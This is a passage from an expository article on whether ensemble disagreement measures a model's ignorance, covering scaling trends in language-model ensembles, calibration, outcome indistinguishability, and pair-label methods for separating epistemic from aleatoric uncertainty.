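The part due to seeds was larger on all four tasks, and the ensembles captured most of it. Jain and Bates conclude that deep ensembles work because they capture the main component of epistemic uncertainty.

This doesn't contradict Abe and colleagues' results, because the two studies measured different things. Disagreement could closely match a bootstrap estimate and still be no higher on shifted pictures than on equally uncertain familiar ones. A sceptic could cite the same table, because most of the disagreement in it came from the randomness of training, and people usually describe epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove. Jain and Bates themselves suggest that a larger ensemble may reduce uncertainty more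 than collecting more data would.

Their proof also assumes that some setting of the model's parameters gives the true probabilities, an assumption they acknowledge may not hold for deep networks. The A-model violates it, since no model that uses only marker A can give 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 to the right patients. With enough data, every retrained A-model would give almost exactly 0.7 to patients with the marker and 0.3 to the rest, whatever the weights on the data or the random seed. Their disagreement would shrink towards zero while each remained wrong by 0.2 for every patient. Only a model that uses marker B can reveal the problem, and even the B-model reveals it directly only for the half of patients on whom it disagrees with the A-model.

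## Does ensemble disagreement still measure ignorance as models grow?

Several researchers have found that larger networks disagree with each other less. This could mean that they know more. But they may also behave like the retrained A-models, whose disagreement disappears while their errors remain. Disagreement would then stop working as a measure of ignorance in the models whose calibration looks best.

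### The standard measure

The variance between members' predictions goes with the Brier score. Most research on large networks uses entropy instead:

$$\text{disagreement} = H(\text{average prediction}) - \text{average of } H(\text{each member's prediction}).$$

Suppose one network assigns 100% probability to a picture showing a cat, and another assigns 100% to it showing a dog. Their average is 50% for each animal, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each network's prediction has an entropy of 0, so the disagreement is 1 bit. If both networks had assigned 50% to each animal, the average would be the same, but the disagreement would be 0. As with the variance, researchers usually interpret the disagreement as epistemic and the members' average entropy as aleatoric.

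Ensemble disagreement measures ignorance only if ignorance makes the members give different answers. Two people who know no Swahili may both give "kichwa means head" a credence of 0.5. They agree, so all their uncertainty is counted as chance. As Ravanbakhsh and colleagues point out, the members' average entropy includes any ignorance they all share.

The calibrated A-model and B-model show both kinds of mistake. The figures are in bits.

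| Patients | Entropy of the average | Members' average entropy | Disagreement | Entropy of the true probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One marker | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| Both markers or neither | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0 | 0.47 |

For patients with both markers, the usual interpretation attributes 0.88 bits of uncertainty to chance, but the true figure is 0.47. For patients with one marker, it attributes some uncertainty to ignorance even though the averaged prediction is exactly right.

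### Ensembles of ensembles

Kirsch (2024) shows in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* that grouping the networks in an ensemble can make their disagreement vanish. Each group, or team, averages its networks' predictions, and disagreement is measured between the teams. If single networks' predictions for a picture have a standard deviation of 0.2, the averages of teams of four have a standard deviation of 0.1, and those of teams of 16 have 0.05. Very large teams all give practically the same prediction.

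Kirsch grouped 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into teams of different sizes, from 24 single networks through 12 pairs to two teams of 12. As the teams grew, disagreement between them shrank towards zero on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of CIFAR-10's ten classes. Disagreement also became slightly worse at distinguishing house numbers from ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures. Kirsch thinks this small decline matters because it is about as large as the difference between the best detection methods and basic ones.

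The 24 networks were the same throughout, so what they had learned had not changed. Their total disagreement is the disagreement between teams plus the disagreement within teams, and regrouping shifts disagreement from between teams to within them.

Some of the fall comes from having fewer teams, since the variance measured across two teams is on average only half of the underlying variance, compared with 96% for 24 teams. But Kirsch found the same collapse in a simpler test that always used ten teams. The networks had to learn a sine curve from four points, and the teams disagreed less as they grew from 1 member to 64, even in the gaps between the points. Random forests, which average many decision trees, showed the same pattern.

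Kirsch then trained ensembles of ten simple networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and varied the width of their internal layers. Wider networks disagreed less about ordinary digits, deliberately ambiguous digits, pictures of clothing and house numbers, while their accuracy on digits hardly changed. Even so, disagreement became slightly better at detecting clothing. Detection depends only on whether clothing causes more disagreement than digits, and it still did. But the average gap in disagreement between clothing and digits shrank, so a user who had chosen a fixed threshold on narrow networks would have missed more of the clothing on wide ones.

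The ranking doesn't always hold. Mohammed Fellaji and Frédéric Pennerath, whose MNIST results Kirsch reproduced, found that detection became significantly worse when similar networks were trained on CIFAR-10.

### Does a wide network contain an ensemble?

Kirsch suggests that a large network works partly as an ensemble of its own components. Each unit adds up signals from many others, and many image classifiers average over regions of the picture just before producing a label. If the components behave a little like separate predictors, a wider network averages over more of them, and an ensemble of wide networks would resemble an ensemble of ensembles.

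Averaging could explain both better calibration and lower disagreement, because it tempers overconfident predictions and removes differences between networks. A larger model could then be better calibrated without having detected anything about its own ignorance, and researchers who checked by measuring disagreement would find less disagreement because of the same averaging.

However, averaging calibrated predictions makes them underconfident, as the A-model and B-model showed. The newer networks in Hekler and colleagues' study were underconfident, but label smoothing could explain that just as well.

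To test the idea, Kirsch tried to extract an ensemble from a single wide MNIST network. The method learned ten masks, each of which kept some of the network's weights and switched off the rest. It favored masks that differed from each other and classified the training digits correctly. The ten sub-networks disagreed nearly as much as ten separately trained networks of the same width.

That is suggestive, but the procedure was designed to find differences, so it may have created some of the diversity it found. The networks it nearly matched were also wide, and their disagreement was already lower than that of narrower networks. For detecting clothing, the sub-networks' averaged prediction did worse than the original network's entropy.

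For larger image classifiers, Kirsch removed the final averaging step and treated the predictions for different regions of a picture as an ensemble. Before temperature scaling, disagreement between up to 49 regions in ResNets identified the pictures to reject better than the original network's entropy did. Calibration error on the remaining pictures was worse. After scaling, the advantage held only among pictures with low uncertainty. Kirsch calls the results mixed but promising and says they do not prove that internal averaging causes the collapse.

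Great width alone need not remove disagreement between networks. Kirsch suggests that infinitely wide networks all make the same predictions whatever their starting weights, and sees a possible connection with the neural tangent kernel, a theory of such networks, but the theory does not always imply this. In *Uncertainty Quantification From Scaling Laws in Deep Neural Networks*, Elsharkawy, Kahn and Hooberman (2025) calculated how much the test loss of infinitely wide networks varies with their random starting weights. The variance followed a scaling law in the amount of training data, whereas it would be zero if the networks all made the same predictions.

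### The errors disagreement can and cannot reveal

Language models allow a more direct comparison between disagreement and error, because researchers can estimate how much of their log loss is avoidable. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues split this avoidable loss in two:

$$\underbrace{\bar L - E}_{\text{avoidable loss}} = \underbrace{\bar L - L_{\text{ens}}}_{\text{visible}} + \underbrace{L_{\text{ens}} - E}_{\text{invisible}}.$$

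Here $\bar L$ is the members' average loss, $L_{\text{ens}}$ is the ensemble's loss and E is the irreducible loss. The visible part is the reduction in loss from averaging, which is zero when the members agree. The invisible part includes every error that the members share.

The ensembles in the main tests average the logarithms of the members' probabilities and then rescale, instead of averaging the probabilities themselves. The gain for a particular text then depends only on the members' predictions, not on which word came next, so it can measure disagreement on a single text. This measure gave similar trends to the standard one.

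In the marker example, each model has an avoidable loss of 0.147 bits per patient. The visible part is 0.063 bits and the invisible part 0.084, so disagreement reveals 43% of the avoidable loss.

The real ensembles came from several families of public language models. Pythia, DataDecide and Delphi have at least three separately trained copies of a model at many sizes. For Qwen, the researchers paired similar-sized models from two generations. They also trained their own small models that predict one character at a time. They tested all the models on web text collected in August 2026, to make it less likely that the public models had trained on it.

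Both parts of the loss fell roughly as power laws. A part proportional to $N^{-\gamma}$, where N is the number of parameters, falls by the same percentage every time N grows tenfold.

| Family | Exponent, visible | Exponent, invisible | Visible share projected at a trillion parameters (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.200 | 0.285 | 19% (12–23%) |
| DataDecide, trained on C4 | 0.162 | 0.240 | 17% (10–20%) |
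| DataDecide, trained on Dolma | 0.152 | 0.256 | 19% (11–23%) |
| Qwen pairs | 0.118 | 0.276 | 33% (17–42%) |
| Delphi | 0.200 | 0.326 | 20% (11–25%) |
| Character models | 0.082 | 0.170 | 13% (11–14%) |

For the DataDecide models trained on C4, a collection of web pages, ten times as many parameters cut disagreement by about 31% and the invisible error by about 42%. At those rates, if disagreement revealed 20% of the avoidable loss at one model size, it would reveal about 23% at ten times that size. The measured shares were lower, about 5% for the smallest model in this series (7 million parameters) and 12% for the largest (1.28 billion).

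Ensemble disagreement shrinks as these models grow, but more slowly than the error it misses. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that ensembles reveal a growing share of the models' ignorance. That is a fair reading, but even in the projections for a trillion parameters, disagreement misses most of the avoidable loss.

The exponents are less certain than three decimal places suggest. For Pythia, the visible exponent is 0.138 if the fit includes all five sizes and 0.200 if it includes only the three sizes above 60 million parameters. The table uses 0.200 so that both Pythia exponents come from the same three models.

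A bigger uncertainty is the irreducible loss of web text. The best fit puts it at 0.317 nats per byte (a nat is about 1.44 bits), with a range from 0.260 to 0.334. The upper limit is the lowest loss any tested model had achieved. For the largest C4 model, the visible share is 12% at the top of this range and 8% at the bottom. The share rises with model size throughout the range, but the trend would reverse in the public families if the irreducible loss were below about 0.14 to 0.20, depending on the family.

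It is also unclear whether the invisible part or the total avoidable loss follows a power law. Both assumptions fit the existing models about equally well. They can't both hold forever, because if the total kept falling faster than its visible part, it would eventually be smaller than that part.

### Does disagreement show where a model is ignorant?

These averages do not show whether disagreement is high where a model is ignorant. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also tested this, one piece of text at a time, and their results are the most direct evidence.

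No one knows the true probabilities of the next word, so they used a stronger model's predictions as a stand-in. For the Qwen pairs, for example, the reference was a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. They estimated the ensemble members' ignorance at each point in the text by measuring how far the members' predictions were from the reference's. Then they compared three ways of predicting this distance: the ensemble's disagreement, the entropy of one member's prediction, and a simple probe trained on that member's internal state.

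The table shows R², the share of the variation in estimated ignorance that each method explains, for the largest models tested in each family. A negative value means the method did worse than always guessing the average.

| Family | Disagreement | One model's entropy | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| DataDecide, trained on C4 | 0.27 | 0.13 | −0.08 |
| Qwen pairs | 0.54 | 0.10 | −1.35 |
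| Delphi | 0.35 | 0.12 | −1.59 |

In this test, disagreement did best in all four families. Its advantage over a single model's entropy appeared at the larger sizes, even though the overall level of disagreement fell as the models grew. In the small character models, however, entropy beat disagreement at every size.

High entropy may reflect chance rather than ignorance. After "My name is", for example, a model should spread its probability over many names however much it knows. The Qwen models were very well calibrated, with an expected calibration error between about 0.6% and 1.3% for the next word. Yet for the largest pair, one model's entropy explained only a tenth of the variation in estimated ignorance. A well-calibrated model's uncertainty can evidently be a poor guide to where it is ignorant.

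One reason to be careful with these results is that the reference model can also be wrong. If it shares a misconception with the smaller models, the distance between them will not show it. Shared misconceptions are most likely when the models come from the same family.

Second, disagreement had a built-in advantage because the estimated ignorance includes it. The estimate is the members' average distance from the reference, which equals the disagreement plus the ensemble's distance from the reference. If the ensemble were equally far from the reference at every point, disagreement would predict the estimate perfectly but contain no information about the members' shared errors. Testing disagreement against the ensemble's distance alone would remove this advantage.

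The probe had only 1,152 training examples, so its failure is weak evidence that the network lacks information about its own ignorance. Chen and colleagues had more success using a language model's internal state to correct its confidence.

### Disagreement depends on how the ensemble is made

In *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2025) measured how disagreement changes with model size and the amount of training data for several methods of producing varied predictions. One method, dropout, randomly switches off parts of a single network each time it makes a prediction. Another, IVON, learns a range of plausible values for each weight and samples from it.

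Whether disagreement rose with model size depended on the method and the architecture. In ResNets with about 12 million to 60 million parameters, disagreement rose with size under IVON but stayed roughly flat under dropout. In Vision Transformers under dropout, it fell. The researchers had expected disagreement to rise with size, presumably because a more flexible model allows more explanations of the same data.

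More training data usually reduced disagreement, but disagreement rose with more data when the researchers combined dropout with a training method that favors solutions unaffected by small changes in the weights. When they fine-tuned the language model Phi-2, disagreement stayed flat no matter how much of the fine-tuning data they used. They suspect that pretraining on a much larger dataset had already removed most of the possible variation.

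In Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' terms, all these trends describe only the visible part of ignorance. Rosso and colleagues did not measure the errors the predictions share, so we cannot tell from a flat or rising trend whether the models became more or less ignorant.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also showed that ensemble members disagree less when they share part of their training. To use less compute than training several large models from scratch, one can train a single model part of the way and then continue it in several versions that see the remaining data in different orders. If the versions share the first half of training, they disagree about 63% less than fully separate models would. If they share the first 90%, the fitted law predicts a reduction of about 82%. LoRA, a popular method that adds small trainable components to an otherwise frozen model, reduced disagreement by a further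 factor of two to four compared with continuing to train the whole model.

Rewarding the versions for disagreeing does not solve the problem. In four small models, such a reward more than doubled the disagreement, but it also made the individual predictions worse, which canceled 93% to 106% of the added benefit from averaging.

A developer who sees low disagreement in a large model's ensemble therefore needs to know how the ensemble was made. An ensemble of variants created late in training can look confident simply because its members share so much of that training.

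### Ignorance that familiar data cannot reduce

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives an example of ignorance that no amount of familiar data can remove. A hidden switch is equally likely to be on or off. In a familiar region, a fair coin toss determines each label, regardless of the switch. In an unfamiliar region, the label is 1 if the switch is on and 0 if it is off. All the training data come from the familiar region.

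The right credence is 0.5 in both regions, but the uncertainty is all chance in the familiar region, as with the fair coin, and all ignorance in the unfamiliar one, as with the Swahili word. One example from the unfamiliar region would remove that ignorance, but a million more familiar examples would not help, since they contain no information about the switch.

The argument also holds when the switch doesn't fully determine the label. If the label in the unfamiliar region matches the switch only 90% of the time, ignorance about the switch accounts for 0.53 bits of the uncertainty, and familiar data never reduce this. Ten unfamiliar examples bring it below 0.01 bits. If only one in a million training examples is unfamiliar, the learner needs on the order of a million examples before the unfamiliar ones make much difference.

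Young uses the example to argue against a common definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data can remove. Under the standard measure, all the uncertainty about the unfamiliar label is epistemic and none is aleatoric. But more training data can't reduce this uncertainty, so the definition makes it aleatoric, which contradicts the measure.

A defender of the definition can reply that "reducible" means reducible in principle, by some data. Young accepts that this removes the contradiction, but the definition then depends on which data someone could collect. Young therefore separates ignorance that more of the same data would remove from ignorance that only different data would. The distinction matters because some systems respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more of the same data.

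The objection holds against the literal definition, but not against the definition of epistemic uncertainty as not knowing the true conditional probability, which doesn't imply that more data would reduce the uncertainty. Young acknowledges that others had already separated the source of uncertainty from whether it can be reduced, and presents the formal proof as the new contribution.

New data can even turn chance into ignorance. Suppose someone tosses two coins out of sight. Knowing how the first landed would not help predict how the second landed. Then a reliable witness reports that the two coins match. The credence for heads on the second coin is still 0.5, but this uncertainty is now ignorance about the first coin, because learning how the first landed would reveal how the second did.

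Young says that a model with this kind of ignorance passes every calibration check. That is true on average over both positions of the switch. But in the noiseless example, a single fixed switch gives every case in the unfamiliar region the same label, so a labelled test set from that region would immediately show that a credence of 0.5 is miscalibrated. The problem is harder to detect when each case has its own switch. For example, a language model could be calibrated if it gave each of many obscure people a 1 in 12 chance of being born in March.

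### When disagreement vanishes or reflects the starting weights

Young proves two theorems about ensembles. The first assumes that the networks can represent the best prediction given the available data, that only one prediction is best, and that training brings every network to it regardless of random seed. The networks' disagreement must then vanish, even if their ignorance stays the same. In the example with the switch, the best prediction is 0.5, so every well-trained network predicts 0.5.

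In a test with eight small networks and labels that matched the switch 90% of the time, disagreement fell from 0.33 bits early in training to 0.0005 bits at the end, while the true ignorance stayed at 0.53 bits. If half the networks had predicted 0.9 and half 0.1, the ensemble would have represented both possibilities, and its disagreement would have matched the true ignorance. Ordinary training removed that variety because it rewards each network for hedging between the two.

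The assumptions fit some models better than others. A network can learn to output 0.5 in the unfamiliar region only if it has trained on many similar problems with different switches. Language models may come close to meeting this condition when they have trained on text about many people's birth months but not about a particular person's. An ordinary image classifier trained only on photographs has had no comparable training for sketches, so its training doesn't determine a single best prediction for them.

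Even for language models, real ensembles are far from the limit. With the C4 exponent of 0.162, cutting disagreement to a tenth would take about 1.5 million times as many parameters. The theorem also requires models to reach the best possible prediction, and the large invisible error suggests that these models have not.

The second theorem covers the opposite case, in which the training data leave some of a model's weights undetermined. Take a model that predicts

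$$f(x) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$$

and has one training example, with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$. Training sets $w_1$ correctly but never changes $w_2$, which stays at its random starting value. If the starting values have variance α², an ensemble's predictions for $x_1 = x_2 = 1$ also have variance α². If the true value of $w_2$ comes from a distribution with variance τ², the correct uncertainty is τ². The ensemble is therefore wrong by a factor of α²/τ², and the developer's choice of starting weights controls that factor. In simulations with 60 weights and 20 training examples, the variance matched the general version of this formula with a typical error of 1.9%.

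Disagreement in this case still ranks inputs perfectly by ignorance, so Young's conclusion that it is just noise from the starting weights is too pessimistic about ranking. For any new input, the ensemble's variance is α²x₂² and the correct variance is τ²x₂². The two differ by the same factor for every input, which leaves the ranking unchanged. This also holds in Young's general version, provided that the true weights are equally uncertain in every direction. Similarly, in the MNIST experiment, the level of disagreement fell but detection did not get worse.

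The second theorem also fits real networks poorly in one respect. In the linear model, two copies with the same starting weights would end up making the same predictions. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues gave pairs of small language models the same starting weights and the same first 0.5% of training, then trained them on the remaining data in different orders. The pairs still disagreed 90% to 104% as much as fully separate models. Most of the disagreement in these language models therefore can't simply be left over from the starting weights, although it depends heavily on how training proceeds.

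### Shouldn't disagreement shrink?

One could reply that disagreement should shrink if larger models are less ignorant. Doctors should also disagree less with each other as they read more, and that wouldn't show that their disagreement fails to measure ignorance.

The reply is largely right for language models on ordinary web text. As these models grow, their estimated avoidable loss falls faster than ensemble disagreement does, so judging a larger model's progress by disagreement alone would, if anything, underestimate it.

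The reply is less convincing for Kirsch's experiments. An average of 12 networks is usually a better predictor than one, so some of the teams' agreement about CIFAR-10 pictures may have been justified. But house numbers belong to none of the CIFAR-10 classes, so averaging cannot make the teams better at classifying them. The wider MNIST networks also agreed more without becoming noticeably more accurate. The reply fails completely in Young's example, where the networks come to agree while the ignorance stays the same.

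Lower disagreement is evidence of less ignorance only when separate evidence shows that errors have fallen too. A hospital that sends a scan to a doctor whenever disagreement passes a fixed threshold would probably send fewer scans after upgrading to a larger model. It would have to check the new model's mistakes on labelled scans to find out whether that was safe, and then choose the threshold again.

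Such checks are scarce for unfamiliar data. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also measured disagreement on chess games, folk tunes in a text notation, chemical formulas and formal mathematical proofs. The models generally disagreed more on these than on web text, and larger models again disagreed less. But the researchers did not estimate how much of the loss on these texts was avoidable, so it is unknown whether disagreement also reveals a growing share of the error there.

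## Is one calibrated probability enough, or must ignorance be reported separately?

Researchers who measure disagreement want a model to report a number for how much it knows as well as a probability, but some decisions don't require that extra number.

Suppose a doctor must decide from an X-ray whether to put a bone in a cast. A needless cast does 1 unit of harm, and leaving off a needed one does 3. If the probability that the patient needs a cast is p, applying one does 1 − p units of harm on average and leaving it off does 3p, so she should apply it whenever p is above 0.25. Suppose her p is 0.5, and she then learns that this is an average and the true probability Q is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8. The expected harm of leaving the cast off is the average of 3Q, which is still 1.5. The spread of Q doesn't change this because expected harm is linear in the probability. The same holds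 for any single choice an agent makes by expected utility.

A calibrated credence is already this average. Half of all patients assigned a credence of 0.5 need a cast, so a doctor who knows only the credence can't do better than to act as if 0.5 were the true probability. In a 2024 post on a statistics blog, *Calibration "resolves" epistemic uncertainty*, Jessica Hullman describes this as the restricted sense in which calibration makes predictions trustworthy for decisions.

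### Predictions that no test can refute

*Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) gives the strongest version of the one-number view. It starts by questioning what an individual's probability is. A cancer patient either survives for five years or doesn't, and nobody can rerun those years. Counting outcomes among identical patients doesn't help either, because with enough measurements no two patients are identical. The paper therefore asks whether anyone could tell real outcomes from ones simulated using the predicted probabilities, rather than whether those predictions equal some hidden probability.

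Take a set of patient records with their real outcomes. Then make a second set by replacing each outcome with the toss of a coin weighted by the model's prediction, so that a patient with a prediction of 0.6 gets a "yes" 60% of the time. A distinguisher is a program that looks at a record and answers 1 or 0. The model is outcome indistinguishable if, for every distinguisher A in a chosen class,

$$\bigl|\,P[A(\text{record, real outcome}) = 1] - P[A(\text{record, simulated outcome}) = 1]\,\bigr| \le \varepsilon.$$

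In the earlier example, every patient had a credence of 0.6 for cancer, although half were certain to have it and half had a probability of 0.2. A distinguisher that could recognise the first half might answer 1 only for the patients in it who have cancer. It would then answer 1 for 50% of the real records and 30% of the simulated ones, and this difference would refute the model. If no program in the class can recognise that half, the model may pass.

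Dwork and colleagues define four levels of the test, which they illustrate with a medical board that audits a survival model.

1. The board sees only the records and outcomes.
2. It also sees the model's prediction for each patient in the records.
3. It can ask the model for predictions about any other patient, real or invented.
4. It can read the model's code.

The second level is essentially multicalibration, with distinguishers in place of groups. The first is weaker, requiring only that the average prediction in each group be right. For distinguishers of size s, a model of size of order s/ε² can pass at either level, however complicated nature is. The upper levels are much more demanding. If the board can ask q questions, the model size that Dwork and colleagues can guarantee grows as q raised to a power of order 1/ε², and they prove that a blow-up of this kind is unavoidable under plausible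 assumptions from complexity theory. They take this as a scientific argument for letting auditors query the risk models that courts use, instead of only reading old predictions.

If a model passes the test with a rich class of distinguishers, there seems to be little more one could ask of its probabilities. Dwork and colleagues consider a world in which every outcome is fixed and half are positive, but no efficient program can predict which ones, much like the patternless labels in the discussion of Barber's theorem. Anyone with limited computing power can then do no better than assign everyone a probability of 0.5.

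The same credence would also pass the test if the outcomes were fair coin tosses. As with multicalibration, passing doesn't show whether the credence reflects ignorance or chance.

### When it matters where the uncertainty comes from

The doctor may have a third option, which is to ask a specialist to read the same X-ray. Suppose the credence is 0.5. If she acts at once, she should apply the cast, at an expected harm of 0.5. If the picture is truly ambiguous, the specialist can't reduce that harm. But if half of the scans with this credence clearly call for a cast and the other half clearly don't, a specialist who can see the difference removes all of it. If the consultation itself adds a harm of 0.2, consulting raises the total expected harm to 0.7 in the first case and lowers it to 0.2 in the second, even though the calibrated credence is the same in both.

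A classifier that abstains when its confidence is low has this problem too. It sends both kinds of scan to the specialist, who can help with only one kind. For the ambiguous scans, the hospital would do better to take another picture.

Ignorance doesn't always matter, even when a specialist is available. If Q is either 0.4 or 0.6, the doctor should apply the cast because both numbers are above 0.25, so finding out which is right wouldn't change the decision.

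Heiss and colleagues make a similar point about ensembles, whose average prediction does not show whether the members agree. A patient might reasonably act differently if all their doctors say they are too unsure to make a diagnosis than if the doctors confidently contradict each other. In the second case, for instance, it is worth finding out what each doctor saw.

Their own method uses this difference to improve the single probability. It adjusts an ensemble with two constants, one for how confident each member is and one for how much the members differ, and fits both by minimizing log loss on labelled data. On text classification, this lowered log loss by up to 15% compared with existing calibration methods. Five adjusted models could beat temperature-scaled ensembles of up to 50. Disagreement evidently helps get the probability right, but these results don't show that the adjusted disagreement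 equals the model's ignorance, because the method is judged only by its averaged prediction.

Hullman explains why the one-number view is hard to argue with if we judge models only by their average loss. If a model is penalised for each wrong label, it needs to learn only the most likely label, so even first-order probabilities are superfluous. Log loss requires those probabilities but nothing beyond them. She still sees value in a separate account of ignorance, because it helps people communicate what they believe and find out what went wrong when a model fails.

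These reasons are sound, but the specialist example provides a stronger one, because lacking the information leaves the doctor worse off by the one-number view's own standard. Still, a defender of that view has a good reply. Expected utility theory can treat consulting the specialist as one more act. To evaluate it, the doctor needs the probability that the specialist will recommend a cast, and the probability that the patient needs one if the specialist recommends it. These are ordinary probabilities of things she can observe. On this reply, she lacks a prediction about a second event, and no new kind of uncertainty is required.

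### Why a model can't simply learn to report its ignorance

The direct approach would be to have a model return a distribution over possible values of Q, such as a narrow peak at 0.5 for a fair coin, or half the weight on 0 and half on 1 for an unknown Swahili word. Researchers have proposed several ways to train such second-order models on ordinary data with one label per input. These methods usually penalize the model by the average loss of a probability drawn from its distribution.

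Bengs and colleagues prove that this rewards false certainty. Suppose a coin has landed heads on 7 of 10 tosses. A learner that puts all its weight on 0.7 has an average Brier score of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. A more cautious learner that puts half its weight on 0.5 and half on 0.9 also expects 70% heads, but its penalty is

$$0.21 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.5-0.7)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.9-0.7)^2 = 0.25.$$

The spread adds exactly its own variance to the penalty, so the learner minimizes the penalty by reporting no spread. It would report 0.7 with certainty after 10 tosses, just as it would after 10,000. With losses that curve the other way, the learner puts all its probability on the coin always landing heads, even though it has seen three tails.

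Adding a penalty for moving away from a starting distribution can prevent this collapse. With the right penalty, the result is standard Bayesian inference. But then the reported ignorance depends on the starting distribution, which didn't come from the data. In a follow-up, *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023), the same researchers looked for any other loss that a model would minimize by reporting its ignorance honestly, and concluded that there seems to be no meaningful one.

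Ordinary data are again the obstacle because they contain only one label per input, and we can't tell from one label whether a coin toss or a fixed fact produced it.

### What a second label reveals

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota et al., 2024) uses the X-ray example to show a way round this. Suppose two doctors independently judge every scan to which the model assigns a credence of 0.5. If each scan is ambiguous, the doctors disagree about half of them. If each scan is clear and only the model can't tell, the doctors always agree. One opinion per scan wouldn't distinguish these cases, because 50% of the opinions would be "yes" in both.

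The same method works for the cancer patients if Q now means the share of doctors who would diagnose cancer from the scan. The table compares the real group with one in which every patient's Q is 0.6.

| Two doctors' answers | Everyone at 0.6 | Half at 1, half at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both yes | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| One of each | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| Both no | 0.16 | 0.32 |

Given Q, the probability of two yeses is Q². Over a group with the same credence, therefore,

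$$P(\text{both yes}) - P(\text{yes})^2 = E[Q^2] - (E[Q])^2 = \text{variance of } Q.$$

For the real group this is 0.52 − 0.36 = 0.16, which is the grouping loss. For the other group it is 0.36 − 0.36 = 0. This calculation doesn't require anyone to find the features that separate the patients, so it isn't limited to a lower bound, as the decision-tree estimate of grouping loss is. Barber's impossibility theorem doesn't apply to it either, because the theorem assumes one label per input. With fair coins, a second label would match the first half the time, whereas with fixed labels it would always match.

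### Training on pairs

Johnson and colleagues turn this arithmetic into a training method. They show a model an input with two independent answers and train it to predict both, the second after seeing the first. They compare the model to a student who peeks at a neighbour's answer. A student who already knows the subject gains nothing by peeking, so the amount that the first answer changes the model's prediction of the second measures what the model didn't know. For an answer y,

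$$V = P(y)\,\bigl[P(\text{second is } y \mid \text{first is } y) - P(y)\bigr].$$

A well-trained pair model would give the cancer patients a 0.6 probability of a first yes, and a 0.52/0.6 = 0.87 probability of a second yes after a first. So V is again 0.6 × (0.87 − 0.6) = 0.16. Johnson and colleagues prove that if a model's pair predictions are calibrated, V equals the average squared error of its single-answer credences within every group of cases that it treats alike. They call this second-order calibration. Conversely, any second-order calibrated model corresponds to exactly one calibrated model of pairs.

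Predicting pairs avoids the problem that Bengs and colleagues identified, because the training data contain pairs and the loss scores predictions of pairs. Log loss is a proper score for pairs, as it is for single labels. The method also fits the reply from defenders of a single probability, because its measure of ignorance comes from ordinary calibrated probabilities, although the model has to predict more than one answer.

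The method also gives an interval. For at least 95% of cases with a given V, the true probability lies within √(V/0.05) of the credence. This guarantee is rather loose. An interval of 0.1 on either side requires V to be at most 0.0005, and at V = 0.16 the interval covers every possible probability.

Johnson and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10H, in which more than 50 people labelled each of the 10,000 test pictures from CIFAR-10. For each picture, the share of labels a class received serves as its true probability. In a harder version, the researchers added classes and scrambled the middle of each picture. The table compares each method's estimate of its own squared error with the actual error, summed over classes.

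| Method | Estimated error | Actual error | Estimated, harder task | Actual, harder task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Evidential network | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.031 | 0.418 |
| Pair model, ordinary design | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Pair model, SNGP design | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The evidential network, a second-order model of the kind Bengs and colleagues criticise, badly underestimated its error. SNGP is a network design meant to respond to an input's distance from the training data. The SNGP pair model's error estimates were almost exactly right on average, and the model was as accurate as the ensemble (94.9% on the standard task).

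The ensemble's results are the most informative about what calibration shows. Its actual error nearly tripled on the harder task, but its disagreement stayed at 0.014 and its ordinary calibration error stayed at 0.03, so neither measure revealed that its probabilities had become much worse.

In a second experiment, a small transformer learned to make true statements about digits of π, such as "That's an even number" or "It is spelled S I X". There are many ways to say something true, so any particular sentence has a low probability even when the model knows the digit. Johnson and colleagues therefore divide a sentence's probability by its probability after the model has seen it as the first answer. The choice of wording affects both probabilities, so its effect largely cancels. For digit 2506, which the model hadn't learned, "That's spelled S E V E N" had a probability of 0.2% at first and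 2.4% after the model had seen it, a ratio of 0.09. For "That's an even number", the ratio was 0.53. These ratios are close to the probabilities that someone who knows nothing about the digit should assign, since about one digit in ten is a seven and half are even.

If the pair model is calibrated, one minus the average ratio is an upper limit on the share of its statements that are false. The limit usually held in the experiment. Filtering by the ratio also kept more answers than filtering by probability did, and fewer of them were false. However, some ratios were above 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model, and a few were around 10,000. These extreme values tended to occur when the first answer was malformed and unlike anything in training.

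The third test was a small game called Frozen Lake, in which experts take shortcuts over the ice and always avoid an unsafe patch. The model could see the patch only half the time. Plain imitation would lead it to cross at random when the patch was hidden. But two expert routes from the same episode avoid the same patch, so seeing one route makes a similar one more likely. When the researchers rejected routes whose ratio differed from 1 by more than 0.05, the model stayed off the ice whenever the patch was hidden and still took shortcuts when it was visible.

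### More than two labels

Two labels per patient determine the average and variance of Q, but not its whole distribution. Another group could also have an average of 0.6 and a variance of 0.16 if about 31% of its patients had a Q of 0 and the rest had 0.87. Pairs of labels would then have the same distribution in both groups. Three labels per patient would distinguish the groups, because all three would be "yes" for 50% of patients in the original group and 45% in the new one.

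Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues generalise the idea to any number of labels per case, k. Their model predicts a mixture, such as "half of these scans have a probability of 1 and half have a probability of 0.2". It is higher-order calibrated if the true probabilities have that distribution across all the cases that receive that prediction. The version with k labels is ordinary calibration when k = 1, and Johnson and colleagues studied k = 2. As k grows, the model approaches full higher-order calibration, but the bound on its error shrinks only as 1/√k.

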